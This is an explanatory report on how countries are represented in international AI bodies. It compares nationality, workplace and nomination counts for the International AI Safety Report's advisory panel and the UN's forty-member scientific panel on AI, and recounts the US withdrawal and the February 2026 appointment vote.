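# How countries are represented in international scientific assessments of AI and in political dialogue on AI

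## What it means for a country to be represented in an assessment or a dialogue

Governments have set up both scientific assessments and political dialogues to deal with artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. A scientific assessment is a report in which experts review existing research on a question for policymakers, without prescribing policy. A political dialogue is a meeting or process in which governments speak for their states, whether or not it ends in commitments. The main assessments of AI are the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the annual report of a forty-member United Nations (UN) panel. The dialogues range from the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, to summits whose hosts choose their guests. The usual comparison is with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has summarized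 climate research for governments since 1990.

The organisers of these bodies choose participants by different rules, so a country can be prominent in one body and absent from another. The United States and China hold most of the computing power behind advanced AI, but the technology will affect nearly every country. How much a country's absence matters depends on what role its participant would have had and on what counts as representation.

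### Experts and delegates

The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states sit, created a scientific panel and a political dialogue on AI together. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity, as individual experts who take no instructions from a government or an employer. They must submit one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year to the Assembly on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and UN employees cannot serve. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, it does not represent any single country or group of countries, and the UN does not review or approve its findings.

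The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and civil society groups attend, but the meeting has a segment for senior government representatives, who speak for their states. The Dialogue has no power to regulate or enforce anything. Its two co-chairs write a summary of each session.

A country's absence has different effects in a scientific assessment and in a political dialogue. If a scientific panel had no Brazilian member, it might overlook findings published only in Portuguese or misjudge how Brazilian hospitals use AI, but a careful colleague from elsewhere could in principle fill the gap by reading and asking. In a dialogue, no one else could state Brazil's position or accept an obligation on its behalf if its government stayed away.

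The two kinds of body overlap in selection, because governments can also help choose the members of scientific bodies. These members are then expected to act independently of the governments that nominated them. Organisations can nominate experts too, and experts can nominate themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) describes its Expert Advisory Panel as "representatives nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations", but these representatives gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy. The General Assembly likewise asked the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations for the UN panel.

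### Four ways to count one expert

Grace Mutua, an invented expert, holds a Kenyan passport and teaches computer science in Toronto. The Dutch government, which she once advised, nominated her to a panel, and she researches AI tools for rice farmers in Indonesia. Her seat could be counted as representing Kenya, Canada, the Netherlands or Indonesia, depending on whether the count uses nationality, workplace, nominating government or research subject.

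The expert represents Kenya by nationality, Canada by place of work, and the Netherlands by nomination. If representation means bringing research about a country into the report, the expert represents Indonesia. All four answers are correct, so people can choose the definition that makes a panel look more or less balanced than it is.

A country's total can differ depending on whether authors are counted by citizenship or by the location of their institution. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) covers the more than 660 scientists who will write the IPCC's next three main reports. Half are citizens of countries in the global south, broadly the developing countries, but only 42% work at institutions there. Of the 59 authors who work in the United Kingdom, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya. Thirteen authors work at institutions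 in Saudi Arabia, but only five have Saudi citizenship.

In AI research, the same ambiguity affects counts for the two leading AI states, the United States and China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, followed up 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were working at US institutions in 2019 and had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, and ten had left for Chinese companies or universities. Those 87 count as American by workplace but Chinese by origin, which here means the country of their first degree, a rough stand-in for nationality.

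The right way to count a country's experts depends on what one hopes or fears they will do. If the worry is bias, place of work may matter more than citizenship. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) examines the comments that governments submitted on a draft IPCC summary about cutting emissions. The summary's authors were more likely to accept a comment when it came from the government of the country where they worked. Crippa and Bayer attribute this to career incentives, such as prestigious appointments and research funding, since authors whom governments employed directly did not seem to favour their employer's comments. This explanation is less certain than the pattern itself. A survey experiment that randomly varied the nationality of the commenting government found no effect, which Crippa and Bayer attribute to the artificial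 setting. Also, 182 of the 237 authors were citizens of the country they worked in, which left only 55 for separating the effect of workplace from that of citizenship. Still, the finding is a reason to treat "personal capacity" as a rule about whose instructions experts may take, not as a description of how they behave.

How well a country is represented on the UN panel can depend greatly on whether members are counted by nationality or by where they work. The panel's rules allow no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation. If affiliation means employer, the cap does not limit how many members work in one country. For example, ten members of ten different nationalities could each work at a different American university.

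It is plausible, but not certain, that officials are more likely to read the work of someone they nominated than that of someone who only shares their nationality. Research about a country is the hardest of the four forms of representation to count, and perhaps the most important for the quality of an assessment. A researcher quoted in the Gulf Times observed that in climate science, even when wealthy governments fund studies in or about developing countries, the lead investigators often come from the global north. A country can therefore feature throughout a report that none of its scientists helped write. A panel can also include members whose work has nothing to do with their home countries.

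### Proportional to what?

The representation ratio is a group's share of the seats divided by its share of a stated total. A ratio of 1 means the group has its proportional share of the seats, while a lower ratio means it has less than that and a higher ratio means it has more.

In an invented world of 200 states, a panel has 20 seats. The Islands, a region of 50 small states, has three seats, or 15% of the panel. The Plateau, a region of 20 large and rich states, has five seats, or 25%. The table shows each region's seat share divided by its share of three totals.

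| Total | Islands' share of it | Islands' ratio | Plateau's share of it | Plateau's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 25% | 0.6 | 10% | 2.5 |
| Population | 10% | 1.5 | 25% | 1.0 |
| AI research output | 3% | 5.0 | 50% | 0.5 |

The allocation of seats is unchanged, but the Islands go from less than their share to five times their share, while the Plateau goes from more than its share to less.

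Each total implies a view of what seats are for. Counting states suits a dialogue, because each government speaks for one state, whatever its size. Counting people makes sense if seats should be allocated according to how many people AI affects. Counting research output suits an assessment in that it reflects where the experts are, but it would give few seats to countries with little research, and the shortage of research about those countries may be exactly what an assessment needs to identify.

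The ratio is also a poor measure for single countries. On a panel of forty, one seat is 2.5% of the total, while one state is about 0.5% of the UN's membership. A country with one member therefore has a ratio of 4.8, a country with none has zero, and no country can have a ratio of 1. Counts per head have a similar problem. Carbon Brief's *The gender, nationality and institution of IPCC AR6 scientists*, an analysis of the previous set of IPCC authors, found that small nations were the best represented by population, because a single author produces a high count per head in a very small country. The ratio is more useful for groups of countries, though one seat can still change it noticeably. A fourth member, for example, would raise the Islands' ratio by states from 0.6 to 0.8.

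### Regional groups and the global south

The UN uses five regional groups. Member states formed them to distribute seats on UN bodies fairly by geography, according to the United Nations' *Groups of Member States*. The counts below follow the United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States* and place each state in the group it belongs to for elections.

| Regional group | Members | Share of 193 states | Some members |
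|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 28% | Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 28% | China, India, Japan, Tuvalu |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 12% | Poland, Russia, Ukraine |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 17% | Brazil, Haiti, Mexico |
| Western Europe and Others | 29 | 15% | Canada, France, Türkiye, United States |

The "Others" in the last group include Australia, Canada, Israel and New Zealand. The United States formally belongs to no group, but it is an observer in the Western group and is counted as a member of it in elections. Türkiye takes part in both the Western and the Asia-Pacific group but is counted only in the Western one for elections. These groupings exist for diplomatic convenience and have little to do with AI. A body could fill every Asia-Pacific seat with people from China, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and still appear perfectly balanced by region.

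The terms global north and global south are looser still. Tandon defines the north as North America, Europe, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, and the south as Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and the rest of Asia and Oceania. This definition puts Singapore, Saudi Arabia and China in the south. A rising share of experts from the south might therefore mean more experts from poor countries, or more from China, one of the two states that lead in AI.

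Other sources group countries differently. According to Carbon Brief, the IPCC counted 44% of its previous assessment's authors as citizens of "developing countries" and countries with "economies in transition". That category and the one behind Tandon's 50% for the new authors contain different countries, so comparing the two figures does not show progress. The Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc at the UN, has around 130 members, about two thirds of all states. The General Assembly requires one co-chair of the panel to come from a developed country and one from a developing country, but its resolution defines neither term.

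### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Research on environmental science and policy offers an influential explanation of why the countries of an assessment's members might matter even if the members represent nobody. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examined how scientific information reached decision makers in water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, and concluded that efforts to supply it work only if several audiences at once find them sufficiently credible, salient (relevant) and legitimate. The same group's *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) made the milder claim that efforts with all three attributes are "more likely to be effective".

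Credibility in this sense is whether an audience believes that information meets scientific standards. Most ministers cannot check this themselves, so they rely on proxies such as the standing of the people who took part. Representation can raise a panel's credibility with some audiences and lower it with others. A panel made up entirely of eminent researchers from one or two countries has the strongest credentials on paper, but officials elsewhere may suspect that it serves those countries' interests. If the panel is widened by regional quota, some scientists may suspect that its members were chosen for political reasons.

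Governments' role in choosing experts raises the same difficulty. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a proposal that draws on the IPCC's procedures, attributes the IPCC's credibility to governments' deep involvement in that choice, provided that the scientists stay independent. Cash and colleagues warn that involving decision makers can make the science look biased. Both can be true, because a finance ministry and a machine learning laboratory judge a report by different criteria.

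Information is relevant if it bears on choices that its audience faces. Cash and colleagues give the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity largely ignored because it addressed questions that did not much interest them. Members from a wider range of countries can help prevent this. A government whose companies build no advanced models may care less about how such models behave in a laboratory than about whether existing products work in its languages. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis recommended that the UN panel cover the benefits of AI as well as its risks, to engage as many states as possible.

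Representation bears most directly on legitimacy. Audiences judge whether a process was fair partly by who did and did not take part, and how the organisers chose. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries began to question the lack of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. Such a complaint can be valid even if the report is entirely accurate. For a political forum, legitimacy also involves authority. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) defines a summit's legitimacy as its broadly recognised "fairness, representativeness, and authority" as a venue for decisions. A forum might be considered fair and representative but still lack authority if the states that would have to carry out its decisions did not attend.

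The framework's cases come from environmental and agricultural policy, and none concerns AI. Cash and colleagues claim only that thresholds exist and vary by issue and over time; they do not say where the thresholds lie. This makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever governments ignore a report, somebody can find afterwards that it fell below one of the three thresholds. The framework is more useful for listing the ways an assessment can fail than for predicting which assessment will fail.

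### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

The bodies for AI took shape in under three years. The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and that year the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a temporary advisory body on AI. In 2024 the advisory body proposed a scientific panel and a dialogue open to all states. Member states adopted both proposals that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces the Compact's AI provisions, which call for a panel "with balanced geographic representation" and a dialogue among governments and "all relevant stakeholders". The General Assembly agreed on the terms of both by consensus on 26 August 2025, launched the Dialogue a month later and appointed the panel's members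 in February 2026. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). IISD reported that the panel presented its findings days later in Geneva, at the first full session of the Dialogue. The next session is due in New York in 2027, alongside a review of the Compact at which the General Assembly may decide whether the terms of the two bodies continue.

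## The International AI Safety Report: experts named by invited governments

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, such as writing text or computer code. According to a letter from DSIT, the British technology ministry, the 30 nations present at the Bletchley summit agreed to support an "international, independent, and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. As host of the summit, the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. Its secretariat, which handles administration, is in what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI.

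Bengio's team published an interim version of the report in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Governments nominate the members of an advisory panel, but experts appointed by Bengio write the text. A count of the countries represented on the panel is therefore very different from a count of the countries where the authors work.

### Who can change the text

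Under the rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio had the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. He also appointed established researchers as senior advisers to guide the writers. The secretariat took part in most stages of the work, advising him on whom to recruit, collecting comments and coordinating edits, but it had no formal say over the content.

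According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists reviewed early drafts of the second edition. A consolidated draft then went to the senior advisers, the Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees, companies and civil society groups. The writers considered the comments and made changes "where appropriate". At this stage, Brazil's nominee had no more power to insist on a change than other reviewers such as Microsoft or the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

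The 2024 rules gave the panel some rights that other reviewers lacked. It was to meet at least twice for each report, with Bengio presiding, and he and the secretariat had to seek consensus among its members. For example, a nominee who thought a draft exaggerated the dangers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could say so at a meeting. If the panel remained divided, Bengio would decide. If the near-final version still contained the passage, she could ask for a footnote or an appendix setting out her view, but neither she nor her government could remove the passage.

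These rules formally covered only the interim and final versions of the first edition and called for a review before any later report. The UK government's notice on the panel, *International AI Safety Report* (2024, updated July 2025), still provides for notes of dissent. Bengio and colleagues describe authority over the second edition slightly differently. They say the writers, under Bengio's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content, while he has ultimate responsibility for it. Under both descriptions, the writers decide the content with advice from the panel.

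### The countries on the panel

Twenty-nine nations nominated panel members for the February 2026 edition, as Bengio notes on his website. So did the UN, the European Union (EU) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The table sorts the nations by UN regional group, and the last column shows each group's representation ratio by number of states.

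| Regional group | Nations on the 2026 panel | Number | Ratio by states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and Others | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Kingdom | 13 | 3.0 |
| Asia-Pacific | China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | 9 | 1.1 |
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 3 | 0.4 |
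| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Chile, Mexico | 3 | 0.6 |
| Eastern Europe | Ukraine | 1 | 0.3 |

Measured by number of states, the Western group has three times its proportional share of the panel, and Africa has well under half of its share. The panel is more representative by population, because it includes China and India and its 29 nations together hold more than half of the world's people. The number of developing countries depends on the definition. Fourteen of the 29 are in the global south as Tandon defined it for climate scientists, not counting Israel and Türkiye, which are hard to classify. That number falls to nine if China, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are excluded.

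The nations that Britain invited to the two-day Bletchley summit in 2023 became the member nations of a continuing scientific panel. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a July 2025 notice naming the panel's members, described them as nominees of those 30 nations and of the three organisations. Of the 30 nations, only the United States is missing from the 2026 list. The 2024 rules called for a review of the membership after each AI summit, but in July 2025, after summits in Seoul and Paris, every nation on the panel was still one that Britain had invited to Bletchley. The only addition was the OECD, which joined after the interim report. According to the UK government, only the EU and the UN sat alongside the nations for that report.

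That left 163 UN members outside, among them Argentina, Bangladesh, Egypt, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Poland, Russia and South Africa. Their governments could not nominate anyone, comment on a draft through the panel or ask for a note of dissent, and the 2024 rules gave them no way to apply. Six of the EU's 27 members are on the panel in their own right, and the other 21 have a partial substitute in the EU's nominee. Those 21 include 11 of the 23 states in the Eastern European group, so the group's ratio of 0.3 somewhat overstates its isolation. African states have no such substitute, because the African Union has no nominee. All these states belong to the UN, but its nominee in 2025, the Secretary-General's technology envoy Amandeep Gill, does not speak for any of them.

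Many of the nominees were officials rather than scientists. About half of the 28 people the nations had named by July 2025 held government posts. Kenya chose a deputy director in its ICT ministry, Türkiye chose the head of EU and foreign relations at its industry ministry, and the United States chose a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. Brazil, Chile, China and India chose academics, and Japan chose the chief technology officer of Sony. The seats of Australia and the Philippines were vacant at that point, but Australia later filled its seat. An Australian government notice on Bengio's 2026 report names Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, as the country's representative.

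Under the British notice, members are expected to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries, and officials may be well placed to do that because they already work in a ministry. But they may find it hard to comment on a draft independently of their minister. The 2024 rules, unlike those of the UN panel, do not require members to serve in a personal capacity.

### Where the authors work

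The 2026 edition names 33 writers, including its two lead writers, and 24 senior advisers. The table lists them by the home country of their institution, alongside the nations on the panel. It leaves out two independent writers and a third at Telic Research, which is hard to assign to a country. The Western group includes two advisers at organisations that work internationally, the engineering association IEEE and the AI Collaborative.

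| Regional group | Panel nations | Writers | Senior advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and Others | 13 | 29 | 20 |
| Asia-Pacific | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Africa | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Eleven of the writers work at American institutions and eleven at British ones. Canada, France and Germany have two each, and the Netherlands has one. The only writer at an institution outside the Western group is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. The senior advisers are slightly more spread out, with two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil and one at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile. Another adviser, Fredrik Heintz, works at Linköping University in Sweden, which has no nominee on the panel.

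A count by nationality would give different totals. For example, Marietje Schaake, an adviser at Stanford, is a Dutch former member of the European Parliament. But no plausible recount would make the writing team's spread of countries close to the panel's.

African organisations took part as outside reviewers, including the African Centre for Technology Studies and the technology company Qhala, both in Nairobi, and the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda. Africa's three government nominees and several reviewers could comment on the report, but none of the authors, who decided what to do with the comments, worked at an African institution. The report's phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" is accurate (29 nations and three organisations), but it describes the people who advised on the text, not those who wrote it.

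It is harder to judge whether this concentration distorts the report. The writers do notice some problems that matter mainly outside rich, English-speaking countries. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a shorter October 2025 update to the first edition, warned that developers and researchers run most tests of AI models only in English, which may overstate how well the models perform in other languages. The 2026 edition notes that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These passages show that the writers can write about places where they do not work, but readers cannot tell from the text which studies they overlooked.

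### The United States leaves the list

The United States was one of the 30 nations behind the first edition. The October 2025 update and a second update that November (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still gave the number of countries on the panel as 30. The February 2026 list has 29 names and omits the United States. Bengio confirmed that the American government had declined to back the new edition. He said it commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. The Department of Commerce, where the American nominee worked, did not reply when a journalist asked why.

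The closest thing to an official explanation came about two weeks later, in remarks about AI diplomacy in general. On 20 February, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the AI summit in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). He criticised the UN's Global Dialogue by name and argued that focusing policy on safety and speculative risks protects established companies and excludes developing countries from the AI economy.

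This fits the decision but does not fully explain it, because the safety report has no governing role and recommends no policies. Washington may have been leaving international projects in general, as it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. Or it may have disliked the content. Kratsios complained of "ideological obsessions" with risk and gave climate and equity as examples, but the 2026 edition had dropped the first edition's coverage of bias and environmental impacts. His remark about speculative risks is closer to the report's subject. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

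After the refusal, China was the only one of the two leading AI states still on the list, so the report could no longer claim the backing of both. The panel also lost the member who would have been expected to promote the findings in Washington, where officials have more influence over the companies building advanced AI than those of almost any other government. This is a serious loss if the report's main purpose is to get governments to accept a shared account of the evidence.

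The refusal had much less effect on who produced the text. A third of the writers and at least nine of the 24 senior advisers worked at American institutions, and Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers. The American government had also sent comments before it withdrew its support, although an outside reader cannot tell which passages they changed, if any. Publication did not require any government's consent, so Washington could not stop the report by declining to support it.

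### Speed, author control and the British host

The strongest argument for letting a small team decide is that AI changes quickly. Bengio's team produced the interim report about six months after the Bletchley summit. When Bengio, Clare and Prunkl released the October 2025 update, they explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that even an annual schedule had proved too slow. According to the update, models from early 2024 correctly answered fewer than 5% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, while the best models in August 2025 answered about 26%. A team of only 13 writers produced the November update within weeks, and thirty governments would probably struggle to agree on wording that quickly.

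Author control also prevents governments from bargaining over the findings. The UK government said that IPCC practice had inspired the report's principles, but the report did not adopt the IPCC's plenary approval, in which government delegates and authors agree a summary line by line. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a middle course for the UN's scientific panel, in which an advisory council could amend a report's language by a two-thirds vote on each change and would also approve the final version. The proposal aimed to secure political support from governments, which the safety report lost in the case of the United States.

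On a panel with the safety report's membership, however, such a vote would favour the countries that already dominate it. With 32 members, an amendment would need 22 votes, so any 11 members could block it. The 13 Western nations could do so alone, but the seven from Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe could not, even together. Because the panel lacks power, its uneven membership can do only limited harm.

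The main objection to the design concerns Britain's role as host. Britain commissioned the report, chose its chair and owns the copyright. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat for the 2026 edition work for the UK AI Security Institute, and the other five work for Mila, the Quebec research institute to which Bengio belongs. In 2024 the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, listed the interim report among its own "products". None of this is evidence that British officials altered a finding, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government. But a government that distrusts Britain has little beyond the disclaimer and Bengio's reputation to reassure it. Giving the secretariat to an international organisation would help, though it could slow the work.

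When the first edition appeared in January 2025, the UK government (2025) said it had agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settled on a suitable long-term international home. It added in a press release that talks under the UN's Global Digital Compact and among national AI safety institutes would inform the choice. A year later the secretariat was still in the UK AI Security Institute (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*).

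Including so few developing countries is a separate problem, and speed does not justify it. Panel members only comment, so another twenty nominees would give the secretariat more comments to sort but leave every decision with the authors. The rules also allow Bengio to appoint writers from African, Indian or Latin American institutions without asking any government, though finding specialists in advanced AI outside the usual universities would take some effort.

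As of early October 2026, the latest edition was the one published in February 2026. In that edition, Bengio narrowed the report to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable AI systems, such as help with cyberattacks or loss of human control. The new scope excludes bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the first edition had addressed. Bengio and colleagues say the change was partly to complement the UN's scientific panel. Bengio now co-chairs that panel, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

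## The UN scientific panel on AI: forty experts appointed by the General Assembly

The forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are responsible for the text of its reports. Bengio's safety report has separate groups of writers and advisers, and governments name only the advisers. A seat on the UN panel therefore carries much more influence than a place on the safety report's advisory panel. Governments have no seats on the UN panel and influence it mainly through the choice of members, whom the UN Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints.

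### From 2,600 applications to forty names

UN General Assembly Resolution 79/325, adopted in August 2025, required the Secretary-General to publish an open call with criteria and then recommend a complete list of forty people. Anyone could apply, and governments could nominate candidates. Candidates had to disclose any conflicts of interest in their nomination and promise to take a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing. Members serve for three years and must keep their disclosures up to date.

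Most of the selection criteria leave room for judgement. The Secretary-General had to look for outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, a balance of regions and genders, and candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. Only the ban on UN employees and the limit of two members per nationality or affiliation are strict enough to disqualify anyone. There are no regional quotas, so a list with thirty Europeans could have satisfied both strict rules, although few governments would have accepted it as geographically balanced.

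The limit of two members per nationality guarantees at least twenty nationalities on a panel of forty. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, spread the seats across 37, with only China, Germany and the United States having two members each. The limit on affiliations came closer to affecting the selection, since Princeton University and ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, each have two members.

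The call for applications was open from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat. Around fifty member states may have had no applicant. The UN says it assessed everyone on merit before considering balance, but its account of the process gives no regional breakdown of applications. Latin America might have only four seats because few Latin Americans applied, or because the selectors preferred other candidates, and the published totals fit both explanations.

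Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026. According to the UN's transcript of his press conference, he described the members as "independent of any government, company, or institution". Eight days later, the Assembly appointed all forty, which left governments little time to examine the candidates. At its first meeting, held online on 3 March, the panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa, a Philippine journalist known for her work on disinformation, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Their election meets the requirement that one co-chair come from a developed country and the other from a developing country.

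### Members by nationality

The *Panel Members* page on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's website lists one nationality for each member. The table sorts the members by UN regional group, with Türkiye and Israel in the Western group, and compares each group's share of the seats with its share of UN member states.

| Regional group | Members | Share of seats | Share of states | Ratio by states | Seats if proportional |
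|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and Others | 15 | 37.5% | 15% | 2.5 | 6 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% | 0.9 | 11 |
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% | 0.7 | 11 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% | 0.6 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% | 12% | 0.6 | 5 |

The Western group has nine more seats than a proportional split would give it. Africa and Latin America each have three fewer, Eastern Europe has two fewer and Asia-Pacific has one fewer. Almost half of the Western group's 29 states have a national on the panel. In each of the other groups, the share is between an eighth and a sixth.

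The panel is still more balanced than the safety report's advisory panel, on which the ratios run from 3.0 for the Western group to 0.3 for Eastern Europe. Twenty of the 29 countries with a nominee on the advisory panel also have a national on the UN panel. The UN panel has nationals of 17 other countries, none of which has a nominee on the advisory panel, including Iran, Pakistan, Poland, Russia and seven African countries. Two of the 17 are very small island states, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Some large countries, including Bangladesh and Indonesia, have no national on the UN panel. Neither do Kenya and Saudi Arabia, which both have nominees on the advisory panel.

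The pattern reverses when seats are compared with AI development. According to the panel's first report, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. The United States and China each hold 5% of the seats, so their ratios of seat share to model share are about 0.1 and 0.2. If seats were allocated in proportion to models produced, the panel would have 22 American members, 13 Chinese members and five from elsewhere, but no nationality may have more than two. This limit suits a body that has to study the effects of AI everywhere, though it also means that the panel must get some of its knowledge of how companies build the most advanced systems from non-members.

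### Members by place of work

A few days after the appointments, Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, founder of the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Network, a group that promotes research-based views of AI, counted the panel's members again by where they live and work (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026, in *Tech Futures*). He found nine in the United States and four in the United Kingdom. Counted this way, Africa's total fell from eight to three. The regional counts below combine his country totals with the biographies on the panel's website.

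| Regional group | By nationality | By place of work | Ratio by place of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and Others | 15 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Africa | 8 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |

Ten members from other regional groups work in countries of the Western group, while no member from the Western group works outside it. Among the ten, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia teach at Princeton, Rita Orji of Nigeria is at Dalhousie University in Canada, and Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt is at ETH Zurich. The three African members who work in Africa are Vukosi Marivate in South Africa, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Uganda, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian who runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.

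Some of these placements are debatable. The American total of nine appears to include Ressa, a Columbia University professor who also co-founded Rappler, a news site in the Philippines. Tegawendé Bissyandé is a professor in Luxembourg and co-founded an AI research centre at a university in Burkina Faso, his home country. Abebe Tadesse counts as African by both methods, although his employer is American. Moving two or three people would not change the overall pattern.

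Kherroubi Garcia saw the recount as a sign of the global north's power over technology and of Africa's "brain drain". But he also argued that members who emigrate do not stop being Senegalese, Iranian or Nigerian, and that living in several countries improves their science. This is a good reply if the seats are meant to bring in knowledge. Bissyandé is likely to notice when a claim about AI in schools or clinics would not hold in Burkina Faso, wherever he works. His knowledge of the country could go out of date, but his work with the research centre there makes that less likely.

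The reply is weaker if the seats are also meant to strengthen research in poorer countries. In Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, a former employee of the International Atomic Energy Agency recalls meeting senior officials from countries with too few trained specialists of their own. Individuals had succeeded by studying and working abroad, while institutions at home remained weak. The essay argues that the AI panel repeats this pattern. It also claims, without a breakdown, that more than two thirds of the members come from the global north or hold a second nationality there. The panel publishes one nationality for each member. By that measure, 21 of the forty are from the global south, as Tandon defined it for climate scientists, and 17 are from the north, leaving aside Israel and Türkiye. The claim could be true only if many members from the south also hold a northern nationality.

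Where members work may also affect who influences them. Crippa and Bayer found that IPCC authors favoured comments from the government of the country they worked in. This cannot easily happen on the UN panel, because Resolution 79/325 gives governments no right to comment on drafts. Subtler influence might still arise, for instance if members avoided conclusions that could lose them a grant. The United States, whose government opposed the panel's appointment, would have the most to gain from that.

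### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution by consensus, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the members. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The American representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" but did not criticise any member. She called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She argued that the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, so her objection is better understood as a concern about where its findings might lead.

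Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a large state-owned Russian bank, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Ukraine's representative said that Neznamov's links to Russian institutions, including Sberbank, raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the forty names together, so Ukraine could not reject him without withholding support from the other 39.

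Other governments used the occasion to state what they wanted from the panel:

- Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for the fair inclusion of developing countries in AI governance and regretted that anyone had requested a vote.
- China asked the panel to make capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop their own AI skills and infrastructure, a "core issue". It also wanted the panel's methods and reports to reflect countries at different stages of development.
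- The United Kingdom said that the panel's legitimacy would depend on trust in its independence and rigour. It urged the members to agree among themselves how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

The American vote had no effect on who sits on the panel. Two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve as individuals, and their government cannot recall them. By contrast, when the United States declined to back the safety report, it was no longer listed among the nations on that report's advisory panel. Having experts serve in a personal capacity lets a country keep a presence on a scientific body even if its government objects, but it does not make that government more willing to read the result.

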